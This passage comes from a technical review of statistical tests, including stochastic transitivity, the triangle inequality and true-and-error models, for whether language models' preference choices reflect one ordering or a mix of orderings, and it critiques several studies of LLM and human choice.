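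They then fitted a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who introduced this type of model in 1927. It pictures the chooser as drawing a score for each item from a normal distribution and picking the item with the higher score. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, each outcome x has its own mean μ(x) and its own standard deviation σ(x), which gives

p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

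where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The probability is above 1/2 exactly when x has the higher mean, so the model satisfies weak transitivity and cannot produce a majority cycle. A large σ(x) pulls every choice that involves x towards 1/2.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They chose new pairs as they went along, mainly ones whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs left out of the fit in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean. Accuracy was 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. More capable models tended to have higher accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

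They also report that cycles become rarer as models grow, falling below 1 per cent for the largest. They give the log probability of a cycle as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the random chooser. If these are base-10 logarithms, the rates are about 2.5 and 33 per cent. (Natural logarithms would put the random chooser at 62 per cent, far too high for coin flips.) But coin flips would produce cycles in only 25 per cent of all triples, so these rates may not have the same denominator as the ones in the previous section.

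This is good evidence against the view that models' preferences are random, but weaker evidence for a single ordering. The accuracy figure covers only which item in each pair the model chooses more often, and a mix of orderings can get this right for every pair. In the earlier example, an ordering with 80 per cent of the weight decided every majority. If the other 20 per cent of answers follow an unrelated ordering, the two orderings agree on about half of all pairs. The model always gives the same answer on those pairs, and gives the more common answer 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average confidence, the average share of answers that go to the more popular item, would be 90 per cent, close to GPT-4o's 90.3 per cent.

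The fall in cycles has a similar weakness, because larger models were also more decisive, which by itself reduces one-shot cycles under a single ordering. Many pairs in this set were also easy to rank, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact. The items that Chawla and colleagues used, such as 50 jokes, are more alike. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

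Mazeika and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turned such answers into even splits and made the Thurstone model much better at predicting choices on pairs it had not been fitted to. They conclude that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter.

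### The test that Chawla and colleagues ran

Chawla and colleagues wanted a test that covers every model with equal, independent noise, without assuming a particular curve F. Their test has six steps.

1. For every pair, they calculate the proportion of answers that chose each item.
2. They give each item a Borda score, which is its average proportion of wins against the other 49 items.
3. They sort the items in each triple by Borda score, so that A has the highest and C the lowest. The triple's deficit is the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), minus p(A,C), or zero if that is negative. They average the deficit over all triples.
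4. They plot each pair's proportion against the gap between its two Borda scores and fit the closest curve that never falls as the gap grows. The curve has to pass through 1/2 where the gap is zero.
5. They read a choice probability for each pair off this curve and simulate 1,000 datasets from these probabilities, with as many answers per pair as in the real data.
6. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose average deficit is at least as large as the real one.

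The simulations are necessary because sampling noise alone produces deficits. If three items are exactly tied and the model answers each question ten times, the average deficit is about 0.13. With 80 answers per question, it is still about 0.05. A positive deficit therefore means little unless it is compared with the deficit a single noisy ordering would produce with the same number of answers.

The curve in the fourth step comes from isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring points wherever the data would make the curve fall. For example, three pairs with Borda gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and proportions of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65 get fitted values of 0.60, 0.675 and 0.675. Probabilities from such a curve always satisfy strong transitivity, so any deficit in the simulated data is due to sampling noise.

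Chawla and colleagues say they adapted their test from Singh and Davidov, but the two tests share only the general approach of fitting a transitive model and checking whether what the model leaves unexplained is too large to be noise. Singh and Davidov use a stricter transitive model, in which preferences are exact differences between merits, and they work with real-valued comparisons, leaving yes-or-no choices to later research. They estimate the merits by least squares and use the sum of squared residuals as the test statistic. On expected goals in the 2022–23 English Premier League, their test rejected this model at p < 0.001. A companion paper, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026), develops further tests of the same strict model. With a fixed number of items, these detect cycles much better than the classical test of Kendall and Smith.

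Using Borda scores is an approximation. When the model has answered every pair equally often, the true Borda scores put the items in the same order as the underlying scores, because a higher underlying score improves an item's chances against every opponent. But the fourth step also assumes that the Borda gap between two items determines how often one beats the other. Chawla and colleagues' argument for this assumption requires the underlying scores to be close together. When they aren't, even a chooser that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly can violate the assumption.

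Suppose 48 items have Bradley–Terry scores spread evenly from −3 to 3, and two more items have scores of 8 and 10. The top item beats the second 88 per cent of the time, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.017 because both almost always beat everything else. Two items that are two places apart in the middle of the range have Borda scores that differ by 0.037, yet the better one wins only 56 per cent of the time. No curve that rises with the Borda gap can fit both pairs. The simulated choices then differ from those the chooser would make, and the p-value could be too high or too low. Running the whole test on answers simulated from Bradley–Terry models would show how often it rejects a single ordering by mistake. Chawla and colleagues checked their multi-ordering model on simulated data, but report no such check for this test.

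### Results by model and task

Chawla and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis in "nearly all cases" when they pooled all the answers to each question. They refer readers to an appendix for the deficits and p-values, but the table there covers only a second analysis, in which they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. For each combination, they calculated new Borda scores, fitted a new curve and simulated new datasets. The excess is the observed average deficit minus the simulated average deficit. The medians over the eight combinations are as follows.

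| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.0002 | not reported |

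The largest excess in the table, 0.092, means that p(A,C) falls short of strong transitivity by about nine percentage points more, on average, than expected from the simulated single ordering. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, has the largest excess on every task. Six of the seven models have their largest excess on the moral dilemmas; the exception is Qwen 2.5 14B, which has its largest on half-lives. The excess is positive under every wording and order in all 27 reported combinations of model and task.

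Chawla and colleagues report the significance of these results inconsistently. In the text, they report p below 0.01 for every model and task after the controls, but in the table caption they claim only that every test is significant at 0.05 or better and that most reach 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 simulations allow. The discrepancy makes little difference overall, because chance alone would make only about 11 of the 216 tests (27 × 8) significant at the 0.05 level, and all 216 were.

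The size of the excess matters more than the p-value, because averaging over 19,600 triples makes the test sensitive enough to detect departures of no practical importance. The excess of 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations is statistically significant, but it is only 0.02 percentage points, and an error that small could easily come from the Borda approximation. The approximation is much less likely to explain an excess of 0.09, although only simulations could show how much of that excess it accounts for.

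### What the repeated tests control for

The excess also appears when each wording is tested separately, so it cannot come entirely from pooling wordings that produce different orderings.

Testing each order separately does not deal with position bias in the same way, because the bias is still present in each order. Suppose a researcher lists three items as A, B and C and always shows the earlier item in a pair first. The model has a single ordering, with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.4, but adds 1 to the score of whichever item it sees first. This gives p(A,B) = 0.60, p(B,C) = 0.55 and p(C,A) = 0.60, which is a majority cycle. The cycle arises from a single ordering and a constant preference for the first position, because the bonus outweighs the gaps between A and B and between B and C, but not the larger gap between A and C.

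The pooled analysis contains both orders, which removes a constant position bonus. Each averaged probability still depends only on the gap between the two scores, in the same way for every pair, so strong transitivity still holds. But the pooled analysis also mixes the four wordings, so it cannot rule out an effect of wording. The other analysis can, but it cannot rule out an effect of position. A model sensitive to both could therefore fail both tests even if it had only one ordering for each wording. To exclude this, a researcher would average the two orders within each wording and test each of the four wordings separately. Chawla and colleagues describe a version of the test that averages the two orders, but do not publish its results.

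Neither analysis removes the label effects described earlier, because each pair kept the same two letters throughout.

### Unequal noise

Even if further checks ruled out all of these artefacts, a chooser with one ordering could still violate strong transitivity, because the noise may be larger for some items than for others. In the following example, a chooser draws scores for A, B and C from independent normal distributions.

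| Item | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

The Thurstone formula gives

p(A,B) = Φ(1 / √9.25) = 0.63,

p(B,C) = Φ(1 / √0.5) = 0.92,

p(A,C) = Φ(2 / √9.25) = 0.74.

p(A,C) is 0.18 below the minimum of 0.92 that strong transitivity requires. Yet the means put the items in the order A, B, C, and every majority agrees with that order. A's noise moves the probabilities for both comparisons that include A closer to 0.5, but does not affect the comparison between B and C.

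Rejecting strong transitivity does not by itself refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering*. Thurstone models with equal variances satisfy strong transitivity, but this model has a separate variance for each outcome, as does the example above. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity, and they cite Mazeika and colleagues' model as a leading example of the approach they are testing.

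Unequal noise is also quite plausible for language models, since a model may know far more about some items than others. Chawla and colleagues find that violations on the population task cluster around particular cities, such as Denver for DeepSeek-R1 14B and Louisville for Qwen 2.5 14B. One would expect this clustering if the model's estimate of a city's size varied a lot from answer to answer, but also if several orderings disagreed about where that city belongs, so it does not favour either explanation.

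Their own fits also suggest that something other than several orderings breaks strong transitivity. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has an excess of 0.077, one of the largest in the table, yet its multi-ordering fit has only one ordering. Unequal noise, label effects or quirks in how OLMo compares particular pairs could explain the excess.

The Utility Engineering model does have to satisfy moderate transitivity, and this offers a fairer test of it. Let d(A,B) be the standard deviation of the difference between the scores of A and B. The choice probability p(A,B) then depends only on the ratio of the gap in means to d(A,B). For A and C, the gap is the sum of the other two gaps, while d(A,C) is never larger than d(A,B) + d(B,C). The ratio for A and C is therefore at least

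(gap from A to B + gap from B to C) / (d(A,B) + d(B,C)),

and this always lies between the ratios for the other two pairs. So p(A,C) cannot be lower than the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C). In the example, it is 0.74, which is above 0.63. The argument also works when the noise in different items is correlated, provided it is jointly normal. A clear failure of moderate transitivity would therefore rule out every Thurstone model with normal noise, whatever its variances.

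Chawla and colleagues do not report this test. Their table has a column headed "MST", a common abbreviation for moderate stochastic transitivity, but the caption describes it as a "multiplicative cycle residual". It appears to measure departures from a rule about products of choice probabilities that Bradley–Terry satisfies and models with unequal noise generally break. Chawla and colleagues also say they report excesses for weak transitivity, which would be the most informative, but the table does not include them.

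Chawla and colleagues give one example of a majority cycle. In the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chooses to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. If these majorities are real, no single ordering can explain them under any noise that leaves the higher-ranked item chosen more often. But this is one triple out of 19,600, chosen as an illustration. To use it as evidence, we would need to know how many such cycles the data contain and how many near-ties would produce by chance.

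A more direct test would use the Utility Engineering model itself as the null hypothesis. A researcher would fit a mean and a variance for each of the 50 items, simulate datasets from the fitted model, and compare their deficits with the real ones. Larger deficits in the real data would count against a single ordering with unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues already have the data for this.

### Two senses of "random utility model"

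The term "random utility model" causes some of the confusion. In their main text, Chawla and colleagues use it for a model in which each item has a fixed score, to which the chooser adds independent noise with the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues use it more broadly, for a model in which the noise is independent but varies in size between outcomes.

Choice theorists usually define a random utility model more broadly still, as any probability distribution over complete sets of utilities. On each occasion the chooser draws one set and picks the item with the highest utility. The utilities of different items can be correlated, and the distribution need not centre on one ordering. The earlier mix of ABC, BCA and CAB fits this definition, even though its choices break both strong and weak transitivity.

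Under the usual, wider definition, the multi-ordering model that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random utility model. Their claim that a small p-value indicates a larger deficit than "any random utility model would produce" therefore holds at most for their narrow definition. A reader who assumes the usual definition would conclude that the test rules out the multi-ordering model too.

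The wider definition also shows how close the two explanations can be. A Thurstone chooser draws a new score for every item each time it answers, and those scores put the items in order. In the unequal-noise example, A comes out above B in 63 per cent of draws and below C in 26 per cent, while B nearly always stays above C. This chooser could be described as having a single ordering, ABC, with a lot of noise in A's score, or as moving between ABC, BAC and BCA. The explanations differ in that a Thurstone model spreads its orderings around one set of mean scores, whereas a multi-ordering model can give substantial weight to orderings that have little in common. Because both models draw an ordering for each answer, every Thurstone model will also pass any test that all mixes of orderings pass.

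## Testing whether any mix of orderings could produce the choices

The multi-ordering explanation needs a test it could fail, because evidence against a single ordering is not evidence for several. Strong cycles would rule it out, since a mix of orderings can produce only weak ones.

### The triangle inequality

Suppose a model draws an ordering for each answer and follows it. Then p(A,B) is the total weight of the orderings that put A above B, and p(B,C) is the total weight of those that put B above C. If both are 0.9, the two groups must share at least 0.8 of the weight. In general, they share at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1. Every ordering in both groups puts A above B and B above C, so it also puts A above C. Therefore

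p(A,C) ≥ p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1.

This is the triangle inequality, which researchers usually write as p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1. Its meaning for cycles is clearer after replacing p(A,C) with 1 − p(C,A):

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

An ordering can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the probabilities of those choices add up to at most 2 under any mix of orderings. The same limit applies to the opposite cycle, so the original three probabilities must also add up to at least 1.

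| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Sum | Majority cycle | Fits a mix of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | yes | yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | yes | yes, but only one |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | yes | no |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | no | no |

A mix of orderings can produce the cycle in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. For example, ABC, BCA and CAB could share 80 per cent of the weight equally, and the reverse orderings CBA, ACB and BAC could share the other 20 per cent equally. A single noisy ordering cannot produce this cycle if the higher-ranked item in every pair is still chosen more often.

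If the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 2/3 each, the probabilities sum to 2, the most that any mix of orderings can produce. Every ordering in the mix must then agree with two of the three choices. Only ABC, BCA and CAB do, and they must have equal weights to give 2/3 for each choice. The model must also follow them without error, because any noise would lower these probabilities.

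The cycle at 0.9 is far too strong for any mix of orderings to produce. A model that chose this way might be taking a vote among its orderings before each answer, making a fixed mistake about one of the pairs, or responding to the labels.

In the last case, p(A,C) is 0.6, so every majority agrees with the ordering ABC and the count of majority cycles would be zero. But if A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time each, any mix of orderings must put A above C at least 80 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a similar case, a second professor who chooses A over B and B over C nine times in ten, but A over C only seven times in ten. This professor looks more consistent than the one whose choices form a cycle at 2/3. Yet no teaching timetable could explain the second professor's choices by distance, while a simple one could explain the cycle.

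Choices can therefore satisfy either weak transitivity or the triangle inequality while violating the other. Moderate transitivity, however, implies the triangle inequality, because p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1 is never larger than the smaller of the two probabilities. Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* both satisfy moderate transitivity, so a clear violation of the triangle inequality would rule out both of them and every multi-ordering model. Choices that satisfy the inequality are not evidence for several orderings over one.

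Choices that a mix of orderings could produce do not show that the chooser uses orderings. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or irrationality of preferences?*, fitted 26 models to people's choices in three experiments. Some of the models used rules that allow intransitive preferences, such as comparing options on one feature and moving to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. Mixtures based on these rules also fitted the choices fairly well.

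### Noise that fits within the limit, and noise that does not

Chawla and colleagues fit a model with two sources of noise. Within each component, choices follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, except for a fixed share that are coin flips. No amount of this noise can make the model violate the triangle inequality, because both sources are equivalent to drawing more orderings.

Each draw of Bradley–Terry errors puts all the items in order, as does each draw of Thurstone scores. A coin flip gives the same probabilities as a random choice between an ordering and its reverse, because both split every pair evenly. Replacing each noisy component with the orderings behind it therefore gives a larger mix of orderings, and the triangle inequality holds for any number of components and any amount of this noise. Noise also makes strong cycles harder to produce. If a fifth of all answers are coin flips,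 the strongest possible cycle with equal probabilities falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

A violation does not rule out a single ordering, because the noise may vary from pair to pair. Suppose a model has only the ordering ABC and always follows it when comparing A with B or B with C, but chooses at random between A and C. The probabilities are then 1, 1 and 0.5, and 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1 for any mix of orderings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* uses these numbers to show that choices can fit one ordering with noise but no mix of orderings.

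Random picks may be more common for some pairs than for others. Chawla and colleagues added coin flips to represent language models' random picks in difficult moral dilemmas. A dilemma's difficulty depends on the two people in it, but in the fitted model each component has a single rate of coin flips that applies to every pair.

A low temperature can also make the choices violate the inequality. If a model answers with a single token, the probabilities in the 0.6 cycle rise above 2/3 when the temperature falls below about 0.58. Sampling at such a temperature could lead a researcher to rule out a mix of orderings that fits the model's own probabilities perfectly.

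### Why the directions of the majorities are not enough

The triangle inequality uses the sizes of the choice probabilities. McGarvey proved in 1953 that a mix of orderings can produce any pattern of majorities, so the directions of the majorities alone cannot refute the multi-ordering explanation.

The proof constructs the mix one pair at a time. Adding two orderings with equal weight makes A beat B without affecting any other pair. The first ordering has A, then B, then all the other items in any sequence. The second has those other items in the opposite sequence, then A, then B. Both put A above B, but they rank every other pair in opposite ways, so those pairs remain tied. Repeating this for every pair, with the desired winner in the place of A, gives the whole pattern of majorities.

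The recipe uses n(n − 1) orderings for n items and gives the winner of each pair a probability of 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)). For a three-item cycle this is 2/3, the most that any mix allows. With 50 items it is only 0.5004. Other mixes can often produce larger majorities, but a cycle in the pattern always limits how large they can be.

One such limit applies to any number of items. Across all pairs, the average probability of the majority choice cannot exceed the share of majorities that the best single ordering agrees with, because no ordering in the mix agrees with more. If the best ordering agrees with the majority on 90 per cent of pairs, the average cannot be above 0.9, so no mix of orderings fits a model whose average is 0.95. For three items in a cycle, the best ordering agrees with two of the three majorities, so the limit is 2/3, which is the triangle inequality again.

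### More than five items

For up to five items, some mix of orderings produces the probabilities exactly when they lie between 0 and 1, satisfy p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, and satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple. With six or more items, these conditions are still necessary, but probabilities that satisfy them may not come from any mix.

Choice rates can satisfy all the triangle inequalities even when no mix of orderings could produce them. Suppose there are six items, A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3. Each B is always chosen over the two As with a different number, and every other pair splits evenly. Every ordering in a mix that produces these choices must rank each B above those two As. If an ordering ranks A1 above B1, then B2 and B3 are above A1, and A2 and A3 are below B1, so B2 is above A2 and B3 is above A3. The same reasoning applies to A2 and A3, so each ordering can rank at most one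 A above the B with the same number. In any such mix, p(A1,B1) + p(A2,B2) + p(A3,B3) is therefore at most 1, but the even splits add up to 1.5.

For seven items, *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests directly whether any mix of orderings could produce the choices. Seven items have 5,040 possible orderings and 21 pairs. The paper uses a linear program to search for nonnegative weights on the orderings that add up to 1 and reproduce the choice probabilities for all 21 pairs. If no such weights exist, no mix of orderings can produce those probabilities.

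Fifty items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, too many for the linear program to include. A researcher can still check the 39,200 triangle inequalities (two for each triple) and run the linear program on many random subsets of seven items. A mix of orderings for all 50 items gives a mix for any seven of them, once the other 43 are crossed out of each ordering. One clear failure in a subset would therefore rule out a mix for the full set, though chance failures become likely when a researcher tests many subsets of sampled data. Even if every subset passed, that would not prove that a mix exists for the full set.

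### The Llama study

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied the test to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

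Each model chose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. Song and colleagues took five sets of five gambles from experiments that looked for intransitive choices in people. They worded the gambles in six formats, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a plain number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". They asked about every pair in both orders, with ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a computer's random draws). This produced 20 choices per pair in each format from each model, and 60,000 choices in total.

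They assessed the choices with Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. One model allowed only choice probabilities that some mix of orderings could produce, and the other allowed any probabilities. A Bayes factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for the mix, and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. They tested weak transitivity the same way. Ten language models, five sets and six formats gave 300 tests of each condition.

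Only ten of the 300 tests rejected a mix of orderings, and one of the 300 rejected weak transitivity. All 11 rejections came from chat or instruct models, seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, so the wording may have mattered more than the gambles.

The low failure rate is weaker evidence for a mix of orderings than it seems, because the triangle inequality holds whenever all the probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both listing orders, so a model that always chose "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in a pair in exactly half of its 20 answers and pass every test without comparing the gambles. Song and colleagues do not report how often each model picked the gamble listed first. The base models may have passed only because they were indecisive, which would also explain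 why all the failures came from models with further training.

The mix can also get a higher Bayes factor than weak transitivity simply because it allows fewer possibilities. With five gambles, about 5 per cent of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mix of orderings, compared with 12 per cent for weak transitivity. If every set is equally likely before the experiment, the Bayes factor is the chance, given the data, that the true probabilities satisfy the condition, divided by that initial percentage. Its maximum is therefore about 20 for the mix and about 8 for weak transitivity, so choices that clearly satisfy both conditions will always favour the mix. The model that always outputs "Gamble 1" would get a Bayes factor close to 20 for the mix and about 1 for weak transitivity. For every model except Llama 3 70B Instruct, Song and colleagues found that the mix had the higher Bayes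 factor in most cases, but this is not evidence that the models used several orderings.

The data also have some smaller problems. Some base models rambled instead of choosing, so Song and colleagues had every model complete the phrase "I choose Gamble" with one token, which left no room for reasoning. They estimated the probability of each answer from 20 samples, though they could have read it directly from the model. The appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice. If that is not a misprint, a tenth of the answers are exact copies of others, since the same seed and prompt give the same answer. Because the seed was reset before each question, the same random draws probably also decided the answers to different questions, whereas the Bayes factors assume independent draws. These problems probably don't explain the low failure rate, but the data contain less information than the same number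 of independent choices would.

### Newer models and moral choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, which shares researchers with the Llama study, reports far more failures. It covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4, all with reasoning switched off. Each question described two wrongs, such as a man whipping a pony and a soccer player faking a foul, and asked which was worse. The researchers tested six groups of seven wrongs separately in both orders of presentation, giving 12 sets of choices per model. They took the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer.

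| Model | Sets that fit a mix of orderings (of 12) | Sets that fit one ordering, with every choice at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 1 |

Only 13 of the 60 sets fit any mix of orderings, while 36 satisfy weak transitivity. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the explanation that these models combine several orderings.

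But some of the failures may be tiny. Llama 4 has one set in which it follows a single ordering with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, yet that set fits no mix. GPT-5.2 must have at least one such set too. This is possible because the test has no sampling error to allow for. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.999, then under any mix A has to beat C with probability at least 0.998, so a value of 0.98 counts as a failure. Few people would call such a model intransitive. The linear program allows a small rounding error, but the paper leaves the size of this tolerance blank. It would be more informative to report how much the probabilities need to change before a mix fits.

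Position bias is another possible cause, because each set contains only one order of presentation. Suppose a model ranks C above B above A, with neighbouring scores 2 apart, and adds a bonus of 4 to whichever item comes first. If A comes before B, B before C and A before C, the probabilities are p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.88 and p(A,C) = 0.50. These break the triangle inequality, even though the model has one ordering and a constant bias. Averaging over both orders would remove the violation. In the actual models, reversing the order changed the ranking of the wrongs or which triples broke transitivity in 26 of 30 cases.

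The researchers also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. The averages fit a mix of orderings for every model except Llama 4. Gemini's averages passed even though none of its 12 sets passed individually. Averaging can turn failures into a pass because opposite violations cancel. For example, if each choice in a cycle has probability 0.9 in one set and each choice in the reverse cycle has probability 0.9 in another, the average is an even split on every pair. If every set passes, the average must pass too, because an average of several mixes of orderings is also a mix of orderings.

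These averages remove position bias, but they also combine different wrongs, such as whipping a pony and running over a squirrel, into one item. A better test would average the two orders within each of the six groups, which would leave 30 sets in which the items stay the same. If most of those still failed by a wide margin, neither position bias nor small deviations could explain the result. Anyone could run this test on the published probabilities without querying the models again.

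### The test missing from the main study

Chawla and colleagues report no test of the triangle inequality, although their explanation depends on it. Their evidence that choices violate strong transitivity cannot replace this test, because strong transitivity is much more demanding. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, strong transitivity requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.7, but a mix of orderings requires only 0.4. A probability between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore counts against Bradley–Terry but is compatible with a mix of orderings, while a probability below 0.4 counts against both.

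A mix of orderings may or may not be able to produce their example of a majority cycle among an athlete, an executive and an old woman. They describe only the choice between the old woman and the athlete as strong. If the other two majorities are both 0.6, a mix of orderings allows this one to be as high as 0.8. If the other two are both 0.7, the limit is 0.6, and a strong majority would rule out the explanation that the example is meant to support.

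Sampling noise will break some of the 39,200 inequalities even if the true probabilities satisfy them all. To run the test on their data, a researcher would therefore add up the violations over all triples and compare the total with the totals in datasets simulated from the fitted multi-ordering model. Pooling the four wordings would not create violations as long as each wording contributes the same share of answers to every pair. The fixed letters could create violations, so if the data failed the test, the researcher would need a new run with fresh letters for every question to find out whether the items or the letters were responsible.

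## Testing whether an ordering lasts through a conversation

Choice probabilities do not show whether a model draws a new ordering for every answer or keeps one ordering for several answers in a row. The three choosers below have identical choice probabilities. Each answers blocks of three questions: A or B, B or C, and C or A.

| How the chooser answers a block | p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) | Blocks that contain a cycle |
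|---|---|---|
| Draws ABC, BCA or CAB afresh for every answer | 2/3 each | 1/3 |
| Draws ABC, BCA or CAB once and keeps it for all three answers | 2/3 each | none |
| Has no ordering: follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in two blocks out of three, and the reverse cycle in the third | 2/3 each | all |

The first chooser is the earlier mix of three orderings, which produces a cycle in (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 of blocks. The second never produces a cycle, because one ordering determines every choice in the block. The third produces a cycle in every block. All three satisfy the triangle inequality. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) uses examples like the second and third choosers to argue that no test of choice probabilities can determine whether preferences are transitive.

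The difference matters to anyone who asks a model for advice. A model of the first kind can contradict itself within a single conversation, while one of the second kind gives each user consistent advice but may follow a different ordering for the next user.

### Tversky's gambles

The question of how long an ordering lasts comes from a dispute about human choice. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which smaller prizes came with better chances of winning. In the 2007 dollars that Regenwetter and colleagues use, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Tversky thought some people ignore a difference in chance as small as 1/24 and take the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. Such a person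 picks the first gamble over the second, the second over the third, and so on, but the last over the first.

Tversky first screened volunteers for people who seemed prone to cycles, and eight took part in the experiment. Each answered all ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated choices in between. Tversky found majority cycles and concluded that people can have intransitive preferences. His paper received more than 600 citations in the two decades before 2011, but few of the people who cited it mentioned that Iverson and Falmagne had reanalysed the data in 1985 and found only one statistically significant violation of weak transitivity.

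A mix of orderings can produce a majority cycle, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality instead. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one violation was significant, and another was borderline (p = 0.05). They then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened people, using Tversky's gambles and two other sets. Of the 54 tests, one for each person and set, two showed a significant violation, both by the same person. The test had a reasonable chance of finding violations, since it detected 77 per cent of simulated choosers whose probabilities no mix of orderings could produce.

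### Birnbaum's objection

The p-values in these tests assume that each answer is an independent draw from a distribution that stays fixed throughout the experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues tried to satisfy this assumption by placing other choices between repeats of the same pair. Birnbaum checked their data and found that the assumption probably didn't hold. For 15 of the 18 participants, the further apart two rounds of answers were, the less they agreed, which wouldn't happen with independent draws from a fixed distribution.

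Birnbaum suggests that a person's ordering may last for a while and then change. In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum and J. P. Bahra, a few people's answers fitted one ordering perfectly for at least two rounds of 20 choices, and later fitted the exact reverse for at least two rounds. Such long consistent runs would have been extremely unlikely if these people had drawn a new ordering for every answer. Birnbaum also shows that the change can be gradual, because a slow shift in how much weight a person gives to small chances would reverse an ordering of the five gambles one step at a time.

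His alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has one true pattern of preferences within a block, which may or may not be transitive, and makes independent errors when answering. The true pattern can change between blocks. To separate errors from changes of preference, the researcher asks about each pair twice in every block. If e is the error rate for a pair, the two answers differ with probability

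2e(1 − e),

whatever the person's true preference is. If 18 per cent of repeated questions get different answers, the error rate is 10 per cent. Any further variation between blocks must come from changes in the true pattern.

For example, a person who truly prefers A to B in two thirds of blocks and makes errors 10 per cent of the time will choose A in 63 per cent of answers. Two answers from the same block will differ 18 per cent of the time. If the person instead chose independently each time, with the same 63 per cent chance of choosing A, two answers would differ 46 per cent of the time.

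The model can also estimate how often each true pattern occurs, which cannot be worked out from choice probabilities alone. Birnbaum illustrates this with invented data from 200 blocks. A beats B in 79.5 per cent of blocks, B beats C in 60 per cent and C beats A in 59.5 per cent. These add up to 1.99, just inside the limit of 2 for a mix of orderings. If the answers were independent, this cycle would appear in about 57 blocks, but it appears in 71. The best-fitting true-and-error model has a cycle as the true pattern in 66 per cent of blocks and the ordering ACB in the rest. No version with only transitive patterns fits acceptably.

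### Seven people out of 22

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, applied the model to 22 people, each of whom answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions. The gambles came from a design by Butler and Pogrebna, who chose them to tempt people into cycles. One set contained these three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3 pounds
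- Y always pays 10 pounds
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5 pounds

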